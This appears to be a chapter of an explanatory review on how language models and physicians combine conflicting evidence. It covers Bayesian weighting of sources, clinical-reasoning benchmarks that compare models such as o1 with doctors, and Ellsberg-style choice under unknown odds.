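The doctor may also be unsure how reliable a source is. Suppose there is an even chance that the note is out of date, and that out-of-date notes are reassuring 60 percent of the time whether or not the patient later collapses. The probability of a reassuring note is then 40 percent if he is going to collapse (halfway between 20 and 60) and 60 percent if he isn't. The note's ratio is 2/3, and his risk is 50 percent. Doubt about a source moves its ratio towards 1, so she should give the note less weight without ignoring it. But she needs to know how often notes are out of date to calculate how much less, and the hospital may never have checked.

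Deception is harder to allow for. A patient who is desperate to go home may tell the nurse he feels fine whether he does or not. In that case, his statement is no evidence of how he feels (a ratio of 1), however sincere he sounds. Someone who knows what a reader trusts can also forge an official letter or post the same claim under several names. The reader must therefore consider the source's motives as well as its record. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well LLMs do this, cites research finding that a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's thinking best described how people used advice. It also cites work on a gap in people's vigilance that speakers can exploit.

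### When the text contradicts the model's training

An LLM receives all the sources as one piece of text, and its training determines how much each passage affects the answer. It doesn't normally calculate likelihood ratios. The text may contradict what the model learned in training, for example when a hospital gives it a new treatment guideline that replaces an older one. Passages within the text may also contradict each other, as the nurse's note and the monitor do.

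To study how a model handles text that contradicts what it learned in training, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without the text. They can't use an older model's answers for this. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) points out that the "memory" answers in the ConflictQA dataset came from GPT-4, and newer models may answer differently. Its researchers therefore asked each model every question five times before showing it the conflicting passage.

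For *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. They measured how likely each model was to give various answers, then showed it a message proposing one of them. Under Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its original odds, with an exponent of 1, by a likelihood ratio that reflects how much it trusts the message. In arithmetic problems the exponent was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their own earlier answers. With an exponent of 0.4, original odds of 9 to 1 shrink to about 2.4 to 1. A model that was 90 percent confident would therefore start from about 71 percent, before counting the message as evidence.

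The models moved further from their original view when a number came from a software tool than when the same number came from a user. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still used that answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. The rate reached 99.4 percent in some scientific problems. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will ignore a false laboratory result just because the model can identify it as false when asked.

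### Notes against readings

The Oxford benchmark by Carletti and colleagues tests conflicts within the text, using artificial cases much like the doctor's. A program generated 16 readings of a risk between 0 and 1, spaced a minute apart, and the model had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. In most of the tests, the model also received a short written summary that supported the opposite answer. In one version, a patient's readings rose from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09, but the summary covered 14:26 to 14:33 and described his risk as relatively low. The summary was the better guide because it was more recent and the model had to predict the value at 14:34.

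The researchers created four kinds of conflict, with 2,000 cases of each. Exactly one source was right in every case.

| Conflict | Clue to the right source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text against numbers, same period and quality | None | Qwen3 models followed the numbers; Llama and Mistral relied more on the text; Gemma was the most balanced |
| Older source against newer | Time stamps | Models followed the newer source more consistently than any other clue |
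| Damaged source against intact | Half the readings missing, or a warning that the summary used corrupted data | Most models lost more accuracy than in the test of older and newer sources |
| Observations against an outside forecast | The observations themselves | The worst results; Qwen3 and Gemma were often almost always wrong when the observations came first |

The models were highly accurate when they saw only the right source, so most of their errors came from how they handled the conflict. However, the first test shows only which kind of source each model tended to follow. It can't show bad judgement, because the model had no indication of which source was right.

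The third test is better evidence, because a warning about corrupted data should make a source count for less. But a careful person might fail some of these cases too. When half the readings were missing, the other eight still consistently supported the wrong answer, which made them hard to dismiss.

In the forecast test, the prompt stated that the tool had analysed the same observations the model was given, so the forecast was not an independent source. It would also have looked implausible against those observations, because a risk that had been high for several minutes would have had to drop sharply in the next one. The models could not have known that the researchers had made every forecast wrong, and following a tool that is usually right can be sensible. But some models' near-zero accuracy means that they followed the forecast almost every time, whatever the observations showed. Llama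 and Mistral followed it much less often.

Evidence placed later in the prompt generally had more influence. In the forecast test, accuracy improved substantially when the observations came after the forecast. A hospital could get a different recommendation from such a model by changing the layout of its patient summary.

Carletti and colleagues tested seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had to choose A or B immediately, without any written reasoning. Changing the order or meaning of the two letters altered one Qwen3 model's accuracy on cases with conflicts by 20 percentage points on average, though the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy changed by only 5 or 6 points. The results identify errors worth testing for, but they don't show how often the best current models make them.

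### Larger models and longer documents

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included larger models in a test of 5,781 conflicts. Some of the conflicts had a right answer. In one group, two lines of medical reasoning led to different diagnoses, only one of them correct. Other groups contained false claims written in a scientific style, or statements that were true at different times.

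| Source of the conflict | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Different times | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 19.5% |

The three commercial models did much better than the small one, but all of them got fewer than half of the faulty-reasoning cases right. Stronger models released since then may do better.

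The rest of the conflicts had no single right answer, so a good summary would represent every source. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each document contributed to the models' summaries. When documents described different people or things with the same name, the first document's share averaged 69 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's summary. These cases had about three documents each, so an even share would have been about a third. All seven models favoured the first document.

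Carletti and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards the last source. The models they tested gave a one-letter answer to a short prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the bias mainly in written summaries. That could explain the difference, but neither study tested it. Both results depart from Bayes' rule, under which the order of the sources has no effect.

Yang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually detect from a model's internal activity whether its sources conflicted. Su and Cardie similarly found that models can recognise an ambiguous question and still answer it without mentioning the ambiguity.

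*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these comparisons, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models received up to 16 real biological findings and estimated how likely a related hypothesis was to be true, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain type of cancer cell. Given a true hypothesis and a false one, both models would rate the true one higher about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have earned by always answering 50 percent.

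Part of the problem was that the models began with low estimates, while the researchers had made half of the hypotheses true. Telling the models to start from 50 percent improved their calibration slightly but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. All the untrained models also overreacted to individual findings.

The same study tested whether a supporting and an opposing finding together had the effect implied by their separate effects. For Qwen3, a small open model, the combined effect differed from the implied one by a factor of nearly six in the odds. This is like the doctor working out one ratio for the note and another for the monitor, then using a number quite different from their product. Most of the researchers work for Edison Scientific, and the paper promotes a model they trained to do better.

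None of these studies gave people and frontier models the same conflicting documents, and no such test has turned up elsewhere. Biologists told Igoe and colleagues which kinds of evidence should matter most, but didn't take the test themselves. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which evaluates software for checking clinical notes against patients' other records, used expert-guided annotations as its answer key, so it can't show whether a clinician working alone would find more of the contradictions than the software. Meehl thought people were bad at combining information, and the crew of the Vincennes distorted what their instruments showed, so it would be unwise to assume people would do better than the models.

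### Who made the claim, and how often it appears

A source's name can be useful evidence of its reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The researchers don't claim this ranking is always right, since an individual may know more than an agency about a particular subject.

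When the researchers included the same social media user's claim twice, the ranking reversed and every model favoured that claim over the government's. The second copy shifted the models' preference by 30 percentage points on average, while attributing a single copy to two different users shifted it by only 6. This is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule prescribes, because only a second witness adds evidence.

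Repetition also sways people. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people rated a statement as more accurate if they had seen it before, sometimes even when it came from a source they had reason to distrust. Some larger models may be better at discounting repetition. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B gave less weight to paraphrases than to new documents when its evidence was already divided, while smaller models sometimes gave more weight to the paraphrases.

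Expert labels also have a strong effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. The prompts stated that nine experts, nine friends or nine other LLMs had all given the same answer, which was wrong half the time. These are the shares of wrong answers that the models followed:

| Task | From nine "experts" | From nine "LLMs" |
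|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

When one expert disagreed with one LLM, the LLM changed its original answer in only 7 to 13 percent of cases. When it did change, it switched to the expert's answer 81 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the task.

Following nine experts can be reasonable for a model that accepts the label "expert". If each expert were right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 4⁹, or more than 260,000. The result on the reading questions is more worrying, because the model could have checked the passage. The result on the moral questions is harder to interpret, since "wrong" only means that the answer differed from the dataset's.

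If a doctor includes her own opinion in a prompt and the model agrees with her, she may treat its answer as independent support when it is partly a copy of her own view. A model's deference to experts may depend on how researchers test for it. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo and Mok, 2026), eight LLMs rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but the models' choices didn't match those ratings when they were given examples of how the experts and algorithms had performed.

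### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to label the sources. Carletti and colleagues' results suggest that adding a time to the nurse's note would help more than a general warning that the note may be unreliable, at least with small models. However, labels can't stop repetition from swaying a model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the model's original preference between sources.

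Another approach is to have the model identify the conflict before it answers. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), the model first picks the type of conflict from a list, then uses it to write the answer. It could then report the newer of two statements that were true at different times, for example, but present both sides of a difference of opinion. Just asking for balance seems to achieve less. In *ConflictScore* (2026), three frontier models wrote reports from contradictory passages on 100 topics. Prompts that asked for balance brought only modest gains, and the models still often took one side.

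Developers with access to a model's internal activity can intervene more directly. Yang and colleagues recorded this activity as the model read each document separately, then shifted its activity on the combined documents towards the average of those recordings. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on conflicts between different times rose from 19.5 to 38.7 percent. On the same conflicts, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, rose only from 63.2 to 64.1 percent. Igoe and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 with scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. One version achieved a Brier score of 0.177 (lower is better), well below the frontier models' scores.

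Counting each source only once prevents double counting when its reports are copies of one another, but it throws away useful evidence when their errors are independent. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to count this way on problems in which two sources each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt explained how the reports were related, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer.

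Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems with independent errors, and it made their answers worse. Their average squared distance from the exact answer rose by 0.044, almost the same as the error the rule produces, so their answers must have been nearly perfect without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction on these problems, but the instruction improved its answers when the reports were copies.

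The two strongest models could therefore combine independent reports almost perfectly when the prompt gave the reliability of each report. The doctor's records don't show how reliable the note is or whether one nurse copied another, so a model would have to estimate both before it could combine the reports on her patient as well.

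## Revising a diagnosis as evidence arrives: models against physicians

Evidence about a patient rarely arrives all at once. A hospital doctor may get a nurse's note in the evening, monitor readings overnight and a blood test in the morning. She keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and revises it as new evidence comes in.

Medicine has the fullest direct comparisons of people and models at this kind of work, but three of the main studies seem to contradict one another. Models did worse than experienced doctors in one and failed most questions about differential diagnosis in another, but in the third, a model did better than doctors on real emergency patients. All three included models from OpenAI's o1 series, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

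### Agreeing with a panel of doctors

A script concordance test measures how a new fact changes someone's opinion. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a way to assess clinical reasoning in ambiguous or uncertain situations. Each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, then adds one piece of information. For example, a patient is breathless, the hypothesis is a blood clot in his lungs, and the new information is that one leg is swollen. The test-taker rates how much more or less likely this makes the hypothesis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

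A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and their most popular answer earns full credit. Any other answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If six of ten panellists choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 3/6, 0 earns 1/6, and the negative answers earn nothing.

The test therefore measures agreement with experts, and even experts don't usually score close to 100 percent. Someone whose answers varied as this panel's did would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.77 points on the question. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) found that specialists averaged 76.7 percent on a test in their own field, doctors in training 71.2 percent and medical students 51.6 percent.

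In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a much larger test of this kind in the journal *NEJM AI*, with 750 questions from ten international datasets. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9 percent. The older o1-preview scored 58.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1 percent. Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

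The models chose extreme answers too often, and they changed their assessment when the new information should have made no difference. The extreme answers are partly a matter of wording. "Much more likely" is vague, so a model and a doctor could agree that a swollen leg triples the odds of a clot but disagree about whether that deserves +1 or +2. "No change" is much clearer, so the models' failure to choose it is better evidence of poor judgement.

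PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible when a case is uncertain. The low scores of o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 fit this explanation, but o3, which is also a reasoning model, did best. All of these models are now at least a year old.

The larger problem is that the panel may be wrong, as in any test that treats people's answers as the truth. If a swollen leg is stronger evidence than most of the panellists think, a model that correctly answers +2 loses half a point.

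### One mistake and the answer fails

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models against an answer key. They used 29 practice cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and released the information in stages. Each model answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

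The models did best on the final diagnosis, when they had all the information. Every model got it right more than 90 percent of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. But the failure rate for differential diagnoses often exceeded 80 percent, and the press release puts the rate above 80 percent for every model.

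An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has eight possible conditions, and a model has an 80 percent chance of correctly including or excluding each one, independently of the others. It will get all eight right only about 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸), so it will fail about 83 percent of such questions even though 80 percent of its individual choices are correct.

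The researchers' other results suggest that something like this happened. Each model averaged between 81 and 90 percent accuracy across all the questions, on a measure that evidently gave credit for partly correct answers. On that measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is a substantial weakness, but it does not mean their differential diagnoses were useless four times out of five.

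Strict scoring makes sense when any mistake is dangerous, but it treats all mistakes as equal. A model that omits a heart attack fails just as one that adds an unlikely diagnosis of asthma does. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because a model that kept too many possibilities open would also fail.

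The researchers also left optional reasoning settings switched off, so some models may have performed below their best. Models designed for reasoning still did better than the others. No physicians answered the questions, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. The press release still concludes that AI needs a "human in the loop", but these results don't show that a doctor would have made fewer mistakes on the same lists.

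*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found nearly the opposite pattern when models and physicians wrote ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's differential diagnoses averaged a near-perfect 4.98, while the physicians did better on the patient's current diagnosis. A long list helped DeepSeek because the evaluation gave credit for listing possible diseases comprehensively, whereas one extra condition would have made it fail under Rao's rule.

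### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported six experiments in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). The title of their 2024 preprint began with "Superhuman performance", but they dropped "superhuman" from the published version's title.

Their strongest experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians read the same text from the records at three stages, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess whether each list came from a person or a machine, one chose "can't tell" for 84 percent of the lists and the other for 94 percent.

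The table shows how often a list contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was two patients ahead of the first physician, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

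Between triage and admission, o1 cut its misses from 25 to 14, or by 44 percent. The first physician cut misses by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent. Because o1's rate of improvement was between theirs, the narrowing gap doesn't clearly show that physicians are better at using new information. The physicians also had more room to improve because they started with more misses.

These results are good evidence that a model can match or beat some doctors at suggesting diagnoses from incomplete notes. But they come from one hospital and only two physicians, who specialized in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The scoring was also somewhat subjective, since the two judges gave the same score to only 54 percent of the lists.

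The physicians worked from text alone, without the sights and sounds they normally rely on. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that he listens for hesitation in a patient's voice, examines the patient and calls other people for information. He thinks models are good at combining information that a physician has already collected, but poor at these other parts of diagnosis. On the ward, a model may have only the information that a doctor collects for it.

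The main decisions in an emergency department are who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where each patient should go, rather than which disease a patient has. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that described the results as "emergency room decisions", because o1 had only given second opinions. Wei Xing, a mathematician at Sheffield, pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated in groups such as older people or those with unusual symptoms, which the average would conceal.

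### Do the scores reward long lists?

The largest gap between o1-preview and physicians was in a different experiment, which used questions about how to manage five patients. The model's median score was 89 percent. Physicians using ordinary reference materials had scored 34 percent on the same cases in an earlier study.

The Substack writer allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring favoured the model because it writes longer answers. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, awarded 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, the same as checking whether the patient had enough food, and unnecessary tests carried no penalty. A physician who named only the few tests she would order could not get a high score.

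In another experiment, o1-preview suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The physicians who scored the plan rated it "helpful", one step below full marks. On a real ward, a plan like this could do harm, because false alarms could lead to more tests or to treatment the patient doesn't need. If each of 30 tests had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent.

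The objection is convincing for the management cases. Those results are also doubtful because the physicians' answers came from an earlier study and were graded by different people. But the objection doesn't explain the other results. In the emergency experiment, the model and the physicians could each list at most five diagnoses. On difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview also beat a group of physicians when only the first diagnosis on each list counted, which a longer list can't explain. The model might have seen some of those cases in training, although it did not do significantly worse on cases published after its training data ended.

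allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage was small or absent wherever the scoring rewarded focused judgement. One of his examples is a set of six cases that had never been public, on which o1-preview had a median score of 97 percent, against 74 percent for physicians with ordinary resources. The estimated difference was 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases are too few to rule out chance, but a 20-point estimate is hardly a sign that the advantage was small.

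His better example concerns "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely. Brodeur and colleagues measured how many of these o1-preview included when given only the information available at triage. Its median was 92 percent, which was not significantly better than the results for physicians or GPT-4. With only 18 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, so it doesn't give hospitals good evidence about the mistakes they would most want to avoid.

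### Estimating the odds before and after a test

In the experiment closest to Bayes' rule, Brodeur and colleagues had o1-preview estimate the chance that a patient had a disease, both before a test and after its result, in five primary care cases. An earlier study had collected the same estimates from 553 medical practitioners. Brodeur and colleagues compared the estimates with reference values that experts had derived from published research. Unlike a script concordance test, this comparison could show that most doctors were wrong.

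Suppose a patient has a 1 percent chance of having a disease, and a test is positive for 90 percent of people who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 9, from 1/99 to 1/11, which raises the probability to about 8 percent. A doctor who noticed only that the test is "90 percent accurate" might tell the patient he almost certainly has the disease.

The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the models'. o1-preview performed similarly to GPT-4 overall, but its estimates were much closer to the reference values after a test for reduced blood flow to the heart. According to allenlimd, every group overestimated how likely uncommon conditions were. In Kahneman and his co-authors' terms, the models had less noise than the practitioners but shared some of their bias. If the doctors on a script concordance panel have the same bias, a model will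 score higher by copying it.

### How the same model can pass and fail

How o1-preview compared with physicians depended on the test. It scored far above them on the management cases, but its 58.2 percent on the script concordance questions was lower than the scores of senior residents and attending physicians.

Differences in scoring are part of the explanation. Suppose the breathless patient has pneumonia, and the answer key lists pneumonia, a blood clot, heart failure and sepsis as reasonable possibilities. A model suggests pneumonia, a blood clot, sepsis and asthma. It would get full marks in the emergency experiment because its list includes the true diagnosis, but it would fail under Rao's rule because it left out heart failure and added asthma.

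The tasks also differ: Brodeur's emergency experiment mainly tested recognition of a condition from the overall pattern of symptoms, and McCoy's questions tested the effect of one new fact. A model can recognise pneumonia but misjudge how much a single new fact should change the probability of pneumonia. A doctor might therefore find a model useful for suggesting conditions she hasn't thought of, yet have good reason to doubt it when it sharply revises a diagnosis because of one new result.

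The result also depends on which physicians the models are compared with. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, found that models matched or beat a mid-career physician on an examination as a whole. But on the questions about individual cases, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician.

Newer models tend to score higher. In Rao's study, for example, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did better than their predecessors. But this can't explain why Rao's conclusions were so much gloomier than Brodeur's, because Rao's study included several models more recent than o1. The differences in scoring and task must account for most of the gap.

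### The pull of an earlier estimate

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when a model is given its own earlier judgement, as it would be if a hospital used it throughout a patient's stay. None of the comparisons above isolates this effect. The study used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's chance of needing one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added.

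Seeing its previous assessment made the main model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate in 46 percent of cases and more accurate in 30 percent. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The average error also rose for the other seven models, by as little as 0.4 points. The result for Qwen3-8B was similar when the researchers asked about drugs to raise blood pressure instead of ventilators.

The researchers then replaced the model's previous estimate with an invented one and left the patient's current data unchanged. Raising the invented estimate from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. Using an earlier estimate can be reasonable, since it may reflect information missing from the current data. If the current data were uninformative and the model treated the earlier estimate as fully reliable, Bayes' rule would raise the new estimate by the full 80 points. But relying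 on earlier estimates can also make an early mistake persist after the evidence for it has gone.

Qwen3-8B also changed its risk estimates more when a patient's data worsened than when they improved. When the researchers made a patient's breathing data much worse, the estimated risk rose by 45 points, but a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. This was partly because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but the imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for this. It may be partly justified, because a decline in breathing could be stronger evidence than an improvement of the same size. A hospital that wants to be cautious should still lower its threshold for treatment rather than rely on exaggerated risk estimates, which would mislead anyone who used them for another purpose.

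This is weak evidence about the best current models. The researchers tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B was poor at the task. Given one case in which the patient soon needed a ventilator and one in which the patient didn't, it would rate the first as riskier only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent. The study also can't show whether doctors are less attached to their first impressions than the models, because no physicians made the same estimates.

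Telling the models to consider the evidence first, or warning them against relying on the earlier estimate, did not solve the problem. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that accepted a change caused by the earlier assessment only if the patient's breathing data supported it. The changes that passed this check were more reliable but fewer. A hospital could also ask for a new estimate each time without showing the model its previous one, as long as the request included any earlier readings that still mattered.

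### The models of late 2026

The newest models appear in *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies. It gave 20 models short summaries of 900 artificial patients, written as a general practitioner might record them. Each model had to decide whether the patient needed something beyond routine care, such as an urgent scan or a hospital referral.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, though the next four models scored too close to it to be distinguished. Opus 5.5 missed about 12 of the 640 patients with a serious problem and raised a false alarm for about 72 of the 260 without one. The test counted a miss as seven times worse than a false alarm, a value judgement that another company might make differently.

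GPT-6 Astra's overall miss rate of 2.2 percent concealed the kind of concentrated failure that Xing worried about. The model missed about 14 serious cases in total, and 11 of them were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. A hospital that looked only at the overall rate would not know that the model missed nearly half the patients with this deadly disease. Of the 20 models, however, only the two Llama models missed any blood clots in the lungs or heart attacks.

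Cortico's history shows how much an answer key can distort a result. In the first version of the test, clinicians noticed that many answers marked as failures looked reasonable. The old key gave each disease one level of severity, so it classed the case of a patient on blood thinners with anaemia and black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, as harmless. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick came first and second under the old rules, but scored 60.9 and 11.9 under the new ones.

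The new key has problems too. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both took the test, helped write the assessments that Cortico used to check it, and clinicians have not finished their review. Cortico also left out cases whose right answer could not be determined from the summary. In an earlier check, 27.0 percent of the models' answers to such cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8 percent for the cases it kept. The headline scores are therefore least informative about the ambiguous patients for whom judgement matters most. No physicians took the test for comparison.

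Cortico separately tested whether a doctor's opinion would sway a model. It added a sentence giving the clinician's working diagnosis, always a harmless condition, and reran seven of the models. The added sentence had no consistent effect across them. This differs from what Zeng and Zhang found, but their models were given a numerical estimate and had to produce another number, whereas Cortico's had to decide whether to raise an alarm. A model's estimate of the risk can fall considerably without changing that decision. Cortico also tried only one wording, and a statement that a specialist had confirmed the diagnosis might have had more influence.

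Brodeur and colleagues want hospitals to run prospective trials, which would test models during the care of new patients instead of on old records. Rodman suggests using a model to detect signs that a doctor is about to make a mistake, so the doctor can reconsider in time. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at Edinburgh who commented on the study for Science Media Centre, wants evidence that such tools reduce harm and avoid unnecessary tests. A trial could measure both, so a model that ordered 30 tests for every patient would no longer get credit just for being thorough.

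## Choosing when odds are unknown or values conflict

A doctor who has made a correct diagnosis still has to decide what to do. She may have no idea how likely a new drug is to help her patient. Or she may know the odds for two patients who need the same bed, and have to decide whose claim is stronger.

### Ellsberg's bets

Ellsberg's $100 bet is a simple version of the problem of the new drug. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer the known urn when they bet on red, and they still prefer it when they bet on black.

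No single estimate of the odds in the unknown urn fits both choices. Suppose the player thinks the chance of drawing red from it is r. If she prefers the known urn for a bet on red, r must be below one half. If she also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, 1 − r must be below one half, so r must be above one half. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain her choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

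In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit them, called maxmin expected utility. The player calculates each bet's expected value under every mix she finds plausible, then chooses the bet whose lowest expected value is highest. If she considers every mix plausible, the worst case for a bet on either colour is an urn with no balls of that colour. Either bet on the unknown urn therefore has a worst-case expected value of $0, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn.

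The rule can reject an option that looks better on average. Suppose the player learns that the second urn holds between 40 and 70 red balls.

| Bet | Worst expected value | Best expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Either colour, known urn | $50 | $50 |
| Red, second urn | $40 | $70 |
| Black, second urn | $30 | $60 |

Under maxmin, the player chooses the known urn. A player who thought every number from 40 to 70 equally likely would value the bet on red at $55 and choose it instead. A softer version of maxmin also gives some weight to the best case. With weight w on the worst case, the bet on red is worth 40w + 70(1 − w), so the player chooses the known urn only if w is above two-thirds.

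### Is it a mistake to avoid unknown odds?

According to one argument, it is a mistake to pay to avoid unknown odds, because a player can turn them into known odds for free by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If r is the share of one colour in the unknown urn, her chance of winning is then ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r), which is one half whatever the urn contains.

A doctor usually can't do this, because no other treatment works in exactly the cases where the new drug fails. She may also have good reason to be cautious if the evidence comes from people who want to sell her the drug. But a hospital that always judged new drugs by their worst plausible result would seldom try one or learn how well they worked. Maxmin also takes no account of how likely the worst case is, so its recommendation depends heavily on which cases the doctor considers plausible.

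Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, treat choices as rational when they fit expected utility, the theory that a person should assign one probability to each outcome and choose the option with the best average result by her own values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also measures models against expected utility, but doesn't claim it is the only correct theory and considers maxmin a plausible rival. If a machine avoids unknown odds as people do, its choices could therefore be reasonable or mistaken, depending on which theory is correct.

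### How people choose

People also differ a great deal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions. In every round, participants divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Prices changed from round to round. Participants could avoid the unknown odds by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain accounts, so that they would receive the same payment whichever of the two paid out.

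The researchers scored how closely each person's choices fitted various theories. A score of 0.9 means that the person wasted up to 10 percent of their budget on choices the theory can't explain. Only 28.6 percent of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with 68.2 percent for a broad family of theories that lets people avoid or seek unknown odds. Looser theories always fit better, so the researchers ran the same analysis on simulated participants who made random errors. The fit improved less for the simulated participants than for the real ones, which suggests that many people were responding to the unknown odds rather than being careless.

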